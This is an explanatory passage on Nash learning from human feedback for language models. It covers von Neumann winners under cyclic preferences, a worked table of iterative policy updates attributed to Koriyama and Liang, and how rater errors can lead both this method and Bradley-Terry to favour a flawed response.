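If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response for a language model to learn. One solution is to treat training as a game in which two language models each produce a response and the rater's choice decides the winner. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. Munos and colleagues call this Nash learning from human feedback. In its simplest form, the aim is to find the policy π, a probability for each possible response, that maximizes

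the minimum over all policies π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is also called a von Neumann winner. It wins at least half the time on average against any other policy, and one always exists because the game is the same for both players. In the 120° example, the von Neumann winner produces each response a third of the time. A language model that always produced A would lose 70.4% of the time to one that always produced C. If one response beats all the others, always producing it is a von Neumann winner. In Xing's example, that response is A.

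In practice, training also penalizes drift from the starting model. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a procedure that repeatedly updates the policy. Each new probability is proportional to the starting model's probability for the response, multiplied by e to the power of the response's average log odds against the current policy. Applied to Xing's example, with all three responses equally likely at the start, it gives:

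| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| 2 | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Equilibrium | 46% | 40% | 14% |

The first round is ordinary RLHF with each response's average log odds as its reward. B comes out ahead because it beats C so easily. In the second round C is rarer, so that advantage counts for less and A overtakes B. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic component is small, the equilibrium stays close to the ordinary RLHF solution and the first two rounds capture most of the difference. If cycles among responses are as weak as those in Chatbot Arena votes, Nash learning may change little.

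Koriyama and Liang also object that the method is too pessimistic. It optimizes against the worst-case opponent, but a deployed language model usually faces no opponent, because a user sees one answer and wants it to be good.

The guarantee also concerns only raters' choices between responses, not the quality of those responses. Suppose A is truly best and C worst, and raters pick the better response 70% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C. But a hidden flaw in C leads them to choose it over A 90% of the time. The von Neumann winner then produces C a quarter of the time. Bradley-Terry does even worse because it ranks C first, based on C's highest average win rate, so a developer who picks the top score would always get C. Correcting rater error under either method requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a fact check that reveals the flaw in C.
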